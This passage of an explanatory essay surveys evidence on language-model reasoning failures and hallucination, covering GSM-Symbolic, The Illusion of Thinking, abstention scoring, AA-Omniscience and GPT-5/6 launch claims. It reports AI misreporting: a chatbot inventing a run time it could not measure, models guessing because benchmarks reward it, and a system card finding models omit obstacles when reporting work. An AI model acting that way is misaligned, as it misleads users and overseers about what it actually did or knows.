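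Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander retested only the prompts that the old model had failed, so he could see improvements but not new errors. A model that answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, at random, will fail about 50 of them. If it is asked those 50 again, it will get about 25 right, which looks like great progress even though the model hasn't changed. When Davis ran the full set of questions that he and Marcus had used, he found a smaller improvement and some new errors.

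The same objection applies to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, which reports that GPT-4 solved 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed. But a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would get all 15 right only about once in 33,000 tries, so most of this improvement was probably real.

Marcus was sceptical of step-by-step reasoning too. In 2022 people discovered that GPT-3 did better on some tests if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Davis tried this with a question about when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned in orderly steps that a new cow must be born and that this takes nine months, then absurdly concluded that the cow would be alive again in nine months. GPT-3 had learned to imitate explanations, but nobody had yet trained it to use them to reach right answers.

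### Trick questions and letter counting

After that training, many of the best-known mistakes disappeared. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that o1 correctly answered that 9.9 is more than 9.11, that filling a car with helium won't make it float away, and that 20 pairs of dice can't add up to 250 (the maximum is 240). According to the article, no other language model on the market came close, and it was surprisingly hard to write puzzles that o1 couldn't solve, though a few remained.

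Letter counting improved for a similar reason. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1 could, because it spelled the word out first. The failure went away once the model wrote down enough steps, though it had looked like a deep limitation.

But famous questions make poor tests, because once a failure becomes well known, the question and its answer spread across the web and into later training text. Marcus raised this possibility in 2022, and Alexander tried to rule it out by asking a similar question alongside each original. Automatically generating thousands of variations is more thorough.

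### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version with a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, showing each one eight worked examples first.

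| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (small) | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it (small) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one of the problems with an irrelevant sentence, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and a small model from Meta subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

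Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models copy reasoning steps from their training text and can't reason logically, and say that more training data is unlikely to help. The drops in the second column are weak evidence for this. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected that the original 100 problems are a small sample, so a model whose true accuracy is 95% could easily score 91% or 99% on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under the objection's assumptions.

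Sampling error can't explain the last column, where GPT-4o lost about 32 points. Some of the loss might come from a reasonable guess about what the question means. Nearly every number matters in school exercises, so a pupil might also subtract the small kiwis, and the team reported no scores for pupils. But such a reading doesn't explain every error. In another problem, Liam buys supplies at stated current prices, and the text includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

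The table also shows that reasoning training was helping. Adding two conditions to the problems barely changed o1-preview's score but cut the small models' scores by more than half. When an irrelevant sentence was added instead, o1-preview's error rate was 23%, compared with 37% for GPT-4o. Extending this trend would have led to a more optimistic forecast than Mirzadeh and colleagues made. The table also supports Marcus's bet, since GPT-4o, a later and better model than the GPT-4 he was betting on, still failed more than a third of the problems with an irrelevant sentence.

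### The Illusion of Thinking

Eight months later, a team at Apple with several of the same members published a stronger claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could gradually make harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and eight take 255.

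"The Illusion of Thinking" tested each model 25 times on each puzzle and checked every move with a program. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" turned on, with their ordinary counterparts. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, with less computation, while the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

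The written steps give direct evidence about whether reasoning models catch their own mistakes. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early, then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it often tried wrong solutions before finding the right one. On hard puzzles, it tended to settle on an early wrong solution and never correct it. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models also wrote fewer steps, although they had room for many more.

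Shojaee and colleagues then put a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same point. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Critics answered within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models were running into limits on how much they could write, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution is not the same as a difficult problem. One of its authors thanks Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing". In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded to these and other objections:

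- **Impossible puzzles.** Some of the larger River Crossing puzzles needed a bigger boat than the rules allowed. The team dropped them, and noted that the models mostly failed with only three pairs of passengers, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.
- **Room to write.** The team dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of space.
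- **Random slips.** Models usually pick each word partly at random, which could spoil a long list of moves. With this randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 still failed, and in the Tower of Hanoi it failed slightly sooner.
- **Tools.** A model that can run code could solve these puzzles with a standard program. The team replied that they wanted to test reasoning, as a teacher might ask a student to work out an integral by hand.

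The first correction was necessary, and the second reply is convincing about space. But an early wrong move doesn't by itself show a failure of reasoning. Anyone who copies out a long list makes occasional slips, and with a 2% chance of a slip per move, the first would come at about move 50 on average, however well the person understood the method.

Slips at a constant rate don't seem to be enough to explain the failures, though. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves. To get all 31 right 95% of the time, it could slip on only about 0.17% of moves. At that rate it would still complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 66% of the time, but its actual accuracy was close to zero. So each move must have become harder to get right as the stack grew. The paper shows that these models are unreliable at carrying out long procedures exactly. It is much weaker evidence of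 a fundamental barrier, because the point of failure varied greatly between puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a row in the Tower of Hanoi, but only about 4 in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, in which case more training on them might help.

### Hard problems and odd failures in 2026

The models in these two papers are now more than a year and a half old, and newer ones do much better on harder problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, a month after *The Illusion of Thinking*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

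The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI, which runs it, found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the early score was probably too low. But the correction explains very little of the gain. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would mean only about 9% on the rest.

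This makes it hard to believe that language models can only copy familiar reasoning steps, or that the methods of mid-2025 were close to a barrier. It also suggests that the extra conditions in GSM-Symbolic, which o1-preview already handled in 2024, are no longer a serious obstacle for the best models. It is weaker evidence that models can ignore irrelevant sentences or write out long lists of moves correctly. Research problems rarely include a sentence designed to mislead, and a mathematician who finds a brilliant proof can still make a mistake copying out 255 moves.

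Defenders of the sceptics' view can fairly point out that this progress came from more than size, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a new method. Marcus's bet was about a GPT-4 with "basically the same architecture but with more data". After Alexander claimed to have won his bet with Vitor, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten defended a 2022 claim on the grounds that it was about purely scaling training data. But a forecast that models won't reason well without new methods is of limited use when developers are free to invent them, and they did so within about two years.

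Most of the particular mistakes people listed went away about as quickly as Alexander expected, but his forecast gave a poor picture of what would replace them. In April 2026, when models were already working on research mathematics, the interviewer Laurie Segall showed Altman a viral video in which a man asks ChatGPT's voice mode to time him while he runs a mile. The chatbot couldn't run a timer, but it agreed and then made up a time. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year*, Altman called this "a known issue" and said it might be "another year before something like that works well".

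The man then played ChatGPT a recording of Altman's admission, and it still answered that it could keep time. When he asked it to time another mile and said almost immediately that he had finished, it gave his time as 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

More reasoning steps wouldn't have produced the right time, because the voice model had no clock, just as they wouldn't produce a birthday the model had never learned. OpenAI could connect the model to a timer, which every phone already has, and Altman said the company would add the ability to its voice models. That would fix this failure but wouldn't help with other requests for things the model can't do. A more general fix would be for the model to say when it can't do something, in this case keep time.

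## The fourth expected fix: training models to say they do not know

The fourth expected fix is to train models to abstain when they don't know the answer. Larger models, search and step-by-step reasoning make a model more likely to have the right answer, but they don't determine what it does when it lacks one. In 2023, Schulman described how reinforcement learning could teach models to abstain if their answers were scored the right way. Two years later, Kalai and colleagues tried to explain in the second half of their OpenAI paper why models still guessed.

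### Why guessing pays on most tests

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best policy under this scoring. The proof is trivial, because some possible answer always has at least a small chance of being right.

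Suppose model A always admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while model B knows the same things but guesses when it is unsure. B will score higher on the benchmarks, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores better will keep the one that hallucinates. Students also bluff in exams, but they learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, whereas language models, according to Kalai and colleagues, are always taking a test.

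"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates each reply on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A language model does some or all of the grading on four of the ten benchmarks, so a convincing wrong answer may occasionally get credit.

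Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that additional hallucination tests will help much. If a model starts too many replies with "Certainly", its developer can fix the habit by adding one test for it, because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score. But a model that learns to abstain will do worse on almost every other benchmark.

This argument is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment showing that hallucinations fall when the scoring changes. Developers can also penalize wrong answers in their own training, whatever public benchmarks reward. So the argument explains why developers might be reluctant to train models to abstain, but not why they would be unable to.

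### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. These are the same scores as in the earlier example based on Goldberg's scheme, in which a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering and should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

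| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if a model that is 60% sure answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most benchmarks) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The American SAT used to have them, and India's engineering entrance exam is another example. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, because whether a model that is 60% sure should answer depends on the penalty for an error. Otherwise, the ranking of models depends on an arbitrary choice of penalty, since a small one favors models that answer more often and a large one favors models that abstain more often. If the threshold is stated, a single model can be the best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers.

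The proposal would also add these penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. This is the hard part, since the people who run the leaderboards would have to agree. The penalties also work best for questions with one answer. A biography can contain twenty claims, some of them hedged, so "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't describe it well.

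### A model that abstained on half the questions

OpenAI had already trained a model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, that abstains much more often than the older o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues compare the two on SimpleQA, the test of short, obscure factual questions. The last four rows below are calculated from their figures.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
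| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | 99% | 33% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

(OpenAI's system card from April 2025 had given slightly worse figures for o4-mini.)

The newer model made about a third as many false statements as o4-mini, but it would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Choosing o4-mini would be better only if a wrong answer did less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer did good.

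GPT-5-thinking-mini was also fairly good at choosing when to abstain. If o4-mini had withheld a random half of its answers, about 12 of the rest would have been right and 38 wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave nearly as many answers, but 22 were right and 26 wrong. The two models may know different things, so we can't calculate how many right answers the newer one withheld. But random abstention is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

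GPT-5-thinking-mini was still overconfident. It was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, while a model that accurately followed a 75% threshold would be wrong on less than a quarter. At either penalty in the table, a model that always said "I don't know" would score higher. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so GPT-5-thinking-mini probably does better on everyday questions. But the comparison is good evidence that a developer can greatly reduce false statements without making a model more knowledgeable.

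### Whether hallucination is removable in principle

Some researchers argue that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". This reply works better against some arguments for inevitability than others.

Bender argues that language models learn which words tend to occur together but have no contact with the things the words refer to, so they can't compare a sentence with the world. In her view, the same process produces true and false statements, and a statement is true only when the likely words happen to be the right ones. She concludes that the fault lies in using a text generator as a source of information, and that better training can't fix it.

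Bender may be right that models don't understand what they write, but they may still be able to detect when they are likely to be wrong. SimpleQA showed that answers a model repeats often are more likely to be right, and GPT-5-thinking-mini seems to have withheld mostly wrong answers. A birthday that appears in a thousand documents should leave a stronger trace in a model than one that appears once, and the model can use this difference without any contact with the world.

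Her argument works better for popular falsehoods. A model also learns a myth well when a thousand documents contain it, and may then repeat it with high confidence. Abstaining when unsure doesn't prevent that error.

**LeCun's argument** is about how errors build up. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in talks in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, with no way back. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then:

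(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time can't become reliable without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are too pessimistic. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering, and they do better than ordinary models on difficult problems, partly because they can go back and correct mistakes. The risk of error also varies greatly between tokens. In "She was born on 14 March", almost all the risk is in the date. Kalai and colleagues add that, statistically, a model writing one word at a time matters no more than a person speaking one word at a time.

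Abstention helps because a model can leave out its riskiest claims. Suppose a biography contains 15 claims that are each 99.9% likely to be true and 5 that are each 80% likely to be true, and that errors are independent. The biography has about a 32% chance of containing no errors. Leaving out the 5 doubtful claims raises that chance to about 98.5%, but it also removes 4 true claims on average.

This reply is weaker for tasks where every step is necessary. A model booking a trip can't skip the payment just because it is unsure of the amount. It can stop and ask, which is safer than guessing, but then someone else has to finish the job.

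*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) presents the impossibility proof. The proof is set in a formal world where every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program can produce. A model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

Their proof adapts a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the 19th century. List all the models, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and list all the questions. Then choose the correct answers so that the first differs from model 1's answer to question 1, the second differs from model 2's answer to question 2, and so on. In this invented example, each correct answer is one more than the number in bold:

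| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 2 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 0 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Model 3 gets the first question right but must get the third one wrong. Every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often. The list can include every model that runs within a practical time limit, so a better design doesn't avoid the result.

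The proof's weakness is that it defines the correct answers in terms of the models' outputs. It shows that for any model there is a possible world in which the model makes errors, but not that the model makes errors in ours. Xu and colleagues try to extend the result to the real world by arguing that their formal world is part of it, but real facts don't change to contradict a model.

They also give examples of real questions that are too hard, and these are more convincing. In one, the model must list every string of a given length made from two letters. There are more than a billion strings of length 30, and each extra letter doubles the number. For long enough strings, no existing model could finish the list.

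But a model can say that the list is too long to write. The formal definition counts that reply as a hallucination because it isn't the list, even though the reply is true in the ordinary sense. Kalai and colleagues likewise point out that decrypting a message may be practically impossible, but "I don't know" is still a valid answer.

Xu and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion. They say that a model may refuse any number of questions, and that it would never hallucinate if it refused them all. They maintain that a model that answers even some unfamiliar questions will hallucinate in some formal world, but it could still be right every time in the real world. They also say that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on external knowledge, such as a search engine or a database. Many chatbots now use such sources.

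Inevitable errors can also be extremely rare, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues. Infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a billion, for example, but only one in every billion is. Kalai and Vempala give a simpler case, in which a model that gives every possible text some probability has some chance of writing a false one, but that chance could be one in a trillion. Altman's and Suleyman's predictions could come true even if hallucinations remained possible, so proofs that hallucinations are inevitable were never a good reason to doubt those predictions.

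### What abstention costs

A model that never answers is useless, so it matters how many right answers a model must give up to avoid the wrong ones. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and its confidence always matches its chance of being right. Its confidence is 98% on 500 questions, 70% on 300 and 20% on 200.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 740 | 260 | 0 |
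| Answer when more than 50% sure | 700 | 100 | 200 |
| Answer when more than 75% sure | 490 | 10 | 500 |

Raising the threshold to 50% avoids 160 wrong answers and loses only 40 right ones. Raising it to 75% avoids 90 more wrong answers but loses 210 more right ones. The model could avoid the last 10 wrong answers only by not answering at all, because it is as sure of them as it is of the 490 remaining right ones.

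Real models estimate their chances of being right less precisely, so they must withhold more right answers to avoid the same number of errors. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model had to withhold about half of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. Theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds a similar trade-off for broad classes of languages. A model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

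With search, a model that recognizes that it doesn't know something can look it up, so the user may still get an answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a small model that knows little but judges its own limits well could suit products that work this way. When the search finds nothing conclusive, binary scoring still gives a guess at least as high a score as an abstention.

### A benchmark that penalizes errors

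AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, has the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Its questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question in the benchmark asks for the energy content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident.

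Another language model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ (all questions)

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the Kalai scheme. This penalty is fairly mild, and a lawyer or doctor would probably want a higher one. Even so, only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions.

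The best score has risen more than tenfold since then:

| Date | Leading model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original test | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Later in November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| 24 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| 5 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| 1 November 2026, revised test | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

The last score is not directly comparable with the others, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* warns that most models score lower as a result, but Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 in September to 46 in November. It was 1 point behind the leader on the old version and 8 points behind on the new one, so the best score probably did improve in those two months, by perhaps 7 points rather than the 10-point difference between the raw scores.

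There is good evidence that the models did not improve by memorizing the public questions. Across 86 models, scores on those questions averaged 0.2 points lower than scores on the private ones.

### More knowledge or more caution

A model can raise its index by knowing more or by guessing less. GPT-5.5 is an example of the first. In April 2026 it had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, but its index was only 20, according to Jackson and colleagues. It must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. That is 86% of the 43% it didn't get right, and Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate.

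GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it did not get right, rather than saying it did not know. Across all the questions, which are supposed to need an expert, it still gave more right answers than wrong ones. If it had guessed only as often as xAI's Grok 4.20, which had the lowest hallucination rate at the time (17%), and had lost no right answers by doing so, its index would have been about 50.

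The same arithmetic gives a rough breakdown for other models. The last column leaves out abstentions and partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 76% |
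| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 93% |

Fable 5.1 has a much better index than Claude 4.1 Opus mainly because it answers far more questions correctly. When it doesn't give the right answer, it is more likely than Opus to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

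Carbon's result is probably the best evidence so far for the fourth fix. A year earlier, the leading model gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Carbon gives about thirteen right answers for each wrong one, without search, on a test meant to be difficult. It comes close to the standard that AdamK proposed on Manifold, which was to attempt more than half of the questions on SimpleQA and get no more than about 3% wrong. But Carbon's result is from a different test, and we can't infer from it how Carbon would score on SimpleQA.

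The hallucination rate is a poor guide without the index. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed the model MiniCPM5-1B with a rate of 1%, far lower than any of the leaders, but it was not among the top three on the index. Kalai and colleagues had expected that a small model might recognize its limits more easily. In their example, a model with no Māori can simply answer that it does not know, while one with a little Māori has to judge whether that is enough.

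The trade-off is clearer with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had a hallucination rate of 4% in November, compared with Carbon's 11%, but didn't reach the top three on the index. It must therefore have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Whether it is better than Carbon depends on how much an extra wrong answer matters to the user.

Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its general ranking of models, so developers now have some reason to care about it. But in September it was only one of ten tests in that ranking, and others, such as the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". So the Kalai remedy has spread only a little. The improvement since 2025 may be due more to developers' own training decisions, but they publish too little about those decisions for anyone outside to be sure.

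### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's figures for its newest models measure different things and are easy to misread. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) described this as a fall in Astra's "hallucination rate".

The benchmark is probably much narrower than that. According to the announcement, Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make false claims about its own abilities in one evaluation. The two scores differ by almost exactly that factor, so they most likely come from this evaluation. It would cover errors like ChatGPT's claim that it could time a runner, but not a wrong birthday.

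Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside company, tested the same two models on factual questions a few days later. The hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, both at their highest effort setting, and accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so Astra gave roughly half as many wrong answers. That is a large improvement, but a reader who saw only the 4.2% would think Astra behaves much better than it does when it doesn't know a fact.

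OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. A version for everyday ChatGPT conversations followed about a week later. *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek, says this version greatly reduces hallucinations. As with Astra, the importance of the reduction depends on which kind of hallucination OpenAI measured.

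One of the launch claims concerns Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test that asks models to write legal documents from a set of source files. A document with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

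This is not a hallucination rate, because a document can also fail by missing a requirement. The scoring also still leaves some reason to guess. Suppose the brief requires a fact that the model can't find. A document that leaves the fact out scores zero, and so does one that guesses wrong, but one that guesses right passes. To make honesty the better policy, the test would have to give some credit for admitting the gap or deduct points for making something up.

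GPT-6.2 also got worse at disclosing problems it met in its work. According to OpenAI's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

A model can mislead a user without hallucinating if it doesn't mention a problem it ran into. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five contracts, and the model can't open one of them. If it summarizes the other four and doesn't mention the fifth, every sentence may be true, but the user will still believe that the summary covers all five. A test that counts false statements would miss this. A model could also learn to say "I don't know" when asked a direct question without learning to volunteer what it failed to do.

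## GPT-5 and other flagship models: what was expected and what arrived

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Many people had been waiting for it because they wanted more reliable language models, and many users found it disappointing. But GPT-5 made fewer factual errors than the models it replaced, and its general abilities were close to the trend since GPT-4. Users were disappointed partly because they had heard exaggerated versions of what developers had said, and partly because models released between the two had already delivered most of the improvement.

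### What developers said and what people heard

The most extreme expectation began with a tweet by the software entrepreneur Siqi Chen (2023). On 27 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out, he wrote that he had "been told" GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to reach AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chen used a much easier test, writing that people would "hotly debate" whether GPT-5 was AGI, "which means it will" be.

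In a follow-up, Chen said that this was not a consensus at OpenAI but that "non zero people there" believed it. His first tweet got about 2,700 likes, and the follow-up got 136. The next week, Fox Business repeated the first tweet in *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* and said that GPT-5 could make AI impossible to tell apart from a person.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a more careful claim in June 2024, which people also inflated. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024) reports that she told an audience at Dartmouth's engineering school that computers may show PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" in the coming years. She compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. When an interviewer asked for a date, she answered, "A year and a half, let's say" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO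 says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*), which meant about the end of 2025.

A post on X shortened this to "will be PhD-level" for the next generation, leaving out the part about specific tasks. Digital Trends reproduced the post and presented her comparison as describing the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A few days later, another Digital Trends article pointed out that she hadn't mentioned GPT-5 by name.

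Murati's actual claim, which was limited to "specific tasks", came roughly true. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the version of the model that reasons longest scored 88.4% without tools on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Her claim was also hard to prove wrong, because "specific tasks" could mean whichever tasks the models turned out to be good at. But OpenAI dropped that qualification too. Its announcement offered "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" and compared using GPT-5 to chatting with a friend who has "PhD-level intelligence".

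Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar prediction in 2024. According to The Decoder, he told Reid Hoffman that future models might pass PhD qualifying exams, then added, "It probably sounds like a bigger deal than it actually is." Digital Trends used the remark in an article about how GPT-5 would advance AI. Scott also said at a Microsoft conference that big updates tend to come every two years. The publication Every calculated from this that GPT-5 should arrive by March 2025, five months before it did.

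Sceptics may also have overstated some of the predictions they criticised. In 2025 Marcus recalled Hoffman saying that hallucinations would go away in three months. But in a post marking two years of ChatGPT, Marcus quotes Hoffman telling *Time* in September 2023 that developers could get hallucinations down to about the "human-expert rate within months". Hoffman said he would bet "any sum of money" on it. This was still very optimistic, but human experts make mistakes, so matching them is a much lower standard than eliminating hallucinations. Hoffman may have made the stronger claim on another occasion, but if he didn't, Marcus's recollection is unfair to him.

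### Altman's mixed signals

Altman both encouraged and discouraged high expectations. In January 2025, fans took teasers from OpenAI employees as signs that the company had secretly built AGI. Altman replied that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and asked people to cut their expectations "100x", according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025). He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month.

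Altman said this in response to rumours about AGI, though people sometimes remember it as a warning about GPT-5. In a blog post the same month, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Someone who read both statements could reasonably conclude that AGI was months or a few years away, and that GPT-5 would be a large step towards it.

The delays probably raised expectations further. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported problems with the project in December 2024, when its size was straining OpenAI's computing power. In February 2025 Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap and described the improvements GPT-5 would bring. In April he announced another delay and released o3 and o4-mini instead. Both topped the leaderboards, so GPT-5 had to beat them as well as GPT-4.

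### How OpenAI measured GPT-5's errors

GPT-5 combines a fast model, which answers most questions, with a reasoning model for harder ones, and a program called a router chooses between them. When it announced GPT-5, OpenAI claimed that with web search turned on, the fast model's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and the reasoning model's were about 80% less likely to than o3's.

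OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains where these figures come from. OpenAI took prompts that were representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had each model answer them. Another language model, with access to the web, then picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for major and minor errors. A chart in the OpenAI system card gives the results:

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
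|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
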